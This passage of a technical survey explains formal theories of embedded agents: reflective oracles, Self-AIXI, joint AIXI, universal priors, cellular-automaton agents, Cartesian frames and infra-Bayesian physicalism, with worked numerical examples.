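| Space-time embedding | Whatever the environment allows | The environment stores, runs and can alter the program |
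| *The World Is Bigger!* | The size of the agent's internal state | The environment simulates the agent |

### Reflective AIXI

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, so it can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) removed this limitation by giving the agent and all the environments it considers access to the same "reflective" oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses this kind of oracle.

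The oracle answers questions about machines that choose their outputs partly at random. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, produces a given output with probability greater than some number p. The machine may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p, no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal. If a machine might never finish, the oracle treats the probability of that happening as if it belonged to the possible outputs.

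The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting A is greater than 1/2, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. A probability above 1/2 would make the machine always output B, and one below 1/2 would make it always output A, so both cases are contradictory. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs A exactly half the time, and the answer is correct.

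MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* reports that when agents with a reflective oracle interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the equilibrium requires a player to act at random, the oracle supplies the randomness. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. A player can therefore take seriously the possibility that its opponents reason as it does.

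No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one such oracle is limit-computable. A computer can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, though it cannot determine how close they are. Reflective AIXI can therefore be approximated by a program that keeps improving its choice for as long as it runs. AIXI itself is not limit-computable, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, but nearly optimal versions of it are.

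Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, with one serious limitation. It has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement. Unlike the mail sorter, it has no need to save memory or time. Wyeth notes that AIXI would have no use even for a calculator or a scratchpad.

### Uncertainty about one's own policy

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It uses its percepts to update the weights of the first set and its actions to update the weights of the second. Suppose it gives equal weight to a policy that goes left with probability 0.9 and one that goes left with probability 0.3. If it then goes left, the weight of the 0.9 policy rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

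The agent plans only one step ahead. It estimates how good each action would be if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and takes the action it rates highest. To learn to predict itself, it needs a set of hypotheses that includes its true policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives one using reflective oracles, as do Wyeth and colleagues.

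Even with the right hypotheses, the agent can distrust itself needlessly. Wyeth describes an agent on an island that can jump into the water and then choose either to swim to a better island or to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 40% chance of swimming, jumping is worth only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI plans both steps together, so it jumps and swims. Catt and colleagues' optimality proof relies on an assumption that excludes such cases. In Wyeth's view, this essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth proposed a clearer theorem but later found an error in its proof.

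Predicting one's own actions is more useful when something else can interfere with them. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose the robot misbehaves 60% of the time in such a room. Entering is worth 1 if it behaves as planned and 0 if it misbehaves, while staying out is worth 0.5. AIXI would keep entering, because each time it plans as if it will behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that entering is worth only 0.4 on average and stay out. Wyeth suggests changing Soares's Heating Up game in the same way, so that an overheated processor makes unintended decisions. This account of tampering is partial, because it covers changes to the agent's actions but not to its reasoning.

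### Predicting actions and percepts together

Joint AIXI has a single set of hypotheses, each predicting the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's past actions well therefore gets more weight when the agent predicts its future percepts.

Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the good one, the agent turns left with probability 0.9 and always earns 1. In the bad one, it turns left with probability 0.1 and always earns 0. The turn doesn't affect the reward, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 either way. Joint AIXI treats its choice as evidence about which universe it is in, so it expects 0.9 if it turns left and 0.1 if it turns right. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

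Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this simple way of embedding AIXI would fail, because the agent's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They tested the agent's predictions in about the simplest possible environment, where every action is 0 or 1 and the next percept is a copy of it.

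They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn that each percept copies the action. The probability it assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1, and the product of the probabilities it has assigned to the percepts so far falls towards 0. For AIXI, this product always stays above some positive number, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment. No computer could generate the action sequences that cause joint AIXI to fail.

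A small change, normalizing the probabilities, improves the result. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses allow the history to stop. If it gives the correct percept 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the remaining 0.3 is the probability that no percept comes. Normalization divides both numbers by their total, 0.7, which raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized version learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. So in the copying environment, joint AIXI's lasting doubt is about whether another percept will come. Wyeth and Hutter do not expect the positive result to extend to environments that involve chance, but this remains an open problem.

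Despite the negative result, nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in practice, because it chooses its own actions and might never choose a sequence that causes the failure. Adding a reflective oracle avoids the problem, since the hypotheses can then describe the agent's actions too. Wyeth also shows that with an oracle, joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts by treating itself as separate from its environment can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded.

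### Whose prior these agents use

All three variants of AIXI specify how an agent should calculate its actions, but none ranks the programs that a particular machine can run.

Their priors favour hypotheses with short descriptions, so no designer has to list the possible environments. But the length of a description depends on the language, which someone has to choose. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that Pareto optimality can't identify a good policy. Every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

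Reflective oracles add another choice, because different oracles can lead the same agents to different equilibria. For example, two drivers might each keep to the side of the road that the oracle predicts for the other. They would both drive on the left with one oracle and on the right with another.

Bounded optimality could use reflective AIXI's prior. The designer would score the programs in L_M in environments that can query the oracle, and L_M would still have a best program because it is finite. The environment could then contain very powerful rivals. This would not settle the twin prisoner's dilemma, because an environment that queries the oracle about one program still queries it about that program when the designer considers a different one. With joint AIXI's prior, a program's actions would count as evidence about the world, much as the designer's choice does in the evidential formula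 for choosing programs.

### An agent that its environment simulates

Researchers who study agents with limited capacity usually impose the limit directly, for example by restricting memory or energy use. The 1995 definition does this through the machine M, which runs the agent's program. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world.

One theory places the agent in an environment that can simulate any algorithm and where every part follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. To mark off an agent, one chooses finite sets of cells as its inputs, outputs and internal state. The inputs and internal state must determine the next internal state and the output. The agent's program describes what the world's rule already does in those cells, and no separate machine runs it.

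The agent's limits follow from this construction:

- The agent's internal state is finite, so its memory is too.
- The agent has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of its world.
- The world may need several steps to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent generally can't keep up with everything around it.

Enlarging the agent eases the first limit, but the world remains bigger than any agent in it. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a goal for which an agent smaller than its world should never stop learning. They chose interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They bound the highest achievable interactivity between αC and C, apart from constants, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction less than 1. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that stores part of its history and uses the rest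 of its capacity to search through possible futures.

No program can calculate interactivity in general, so in practice it is estimated from prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future observations and actions. The estimate is the squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the squared error of a copy that keeps learning. If the squared errors are 9 and 4, the score is 5. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is 0. If the policy stops changing instead, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it, which also lowers the score.

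The experiments had no external environment, and the agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. Deep ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero between layers, could not sustain interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which omit that step, did sustain it. Their actions formed a wave that kept changing but was easy to predict over short periods. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot.

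These results come from a task that the agent creates for itself, and the waves it produces have little practical use. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures an agent's ability to adapt, but they call this claim speculative. They suggest that an agent with high interactivity could also learn more useful behaviours, but they did not test this.

The theory ranks agents by comparing the interactivity of different automata. It needs no prior over worlds, because the world's rule is given and also serves as the language for measuring complexity. Bounded optimality is easy to restate in this theory by having the designer fill a fixed region of cells and scoring the outcome by U instead of interactivity. A designer who doesn't know what is in the other cells again needs a prior. This version is close to Orseau and Ring's example of a heart among gliders. Because it assumes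 that the world is local, it is less open to Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that Orseau and Ring's model assumes too little.

### Cartesian frames

The boundary in *The World Is Bigger!* depends on which cells one chooses. In Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, every boundary is a choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. A small frame can be written as a matrix. In the example below, from a set of slides with the same title (Garrabrant, 2020), the agent sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

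| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

The theory derives inputs and outputs from the matrix. An agent controls a fact if one row guarantees it and another rules it out, as with whether the agent has an umbrella in this example. An agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. Here the agent observes whether it is raining. Without the bottom two rows, it would still control whether it has an umbrella but could no longer observe the rain. Garrabrant also adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, though it can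 still guarantee that it has an umbrella unless the meteor strikes.

Swapping the rows and columns makes the weather the agent, and the mathematics works equally well. A frame can also put several things on the same side. Suppose a mail sorter has two bins. Its new computer recommends one, and its old computer sends the letter either there or to the other bin. If the boundary is drawn around both computers, the agent can guarantee that a letter reaches the right bin, but neither computer can guarantee this alone because the result also depends on the other.

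Frames also clarify the problem of heat, because they show that whether two programs count as the same depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If the descriptions leave out temperature, a program that idles and one that multiplies useless numbers have identical rows, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent. If the descriptions include temperature, the two programs' rows differ.

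*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the theory covers what an agent could do, not what it should do. The theory has no utility function or prior and does not rank programs. Still, bounded optimality is easier to restate in it than in the other theories in this section. The rows are the programs in L_M, the columns are environments, and the entries are histories. The designer gives each column a probability and each history a utility, and the bounded-optimal program is the row with the highest average utility. The payoff table for the twin prisoner's dilemma already has this form.

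The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose a row. It doesn't explain how a program that follows deterministic physical laws can have more than one option, which is much of what Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand about Emmy.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without a boundary by having the agent find itself in the world. Its hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives from each hypothesis which programs the universe runs, and the agent is wherever the universe runs its code. Kosoy and Appel use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones because an agent can't fully describe a world larger than itself. Their theory scores a program by the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen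 policy does at least as well. With base-2 logarithms, a program that one random policy in 1,024 matches or beats scores 10. The theorist supplies the prior and the distribution of random policies, and Kosoy and Appel suggest that both should favour simplicity. To restate bounded optimality, a designer could compare these scores for the programs that a given machine can run. But the designer could not choose the goal freely, because the theory requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.
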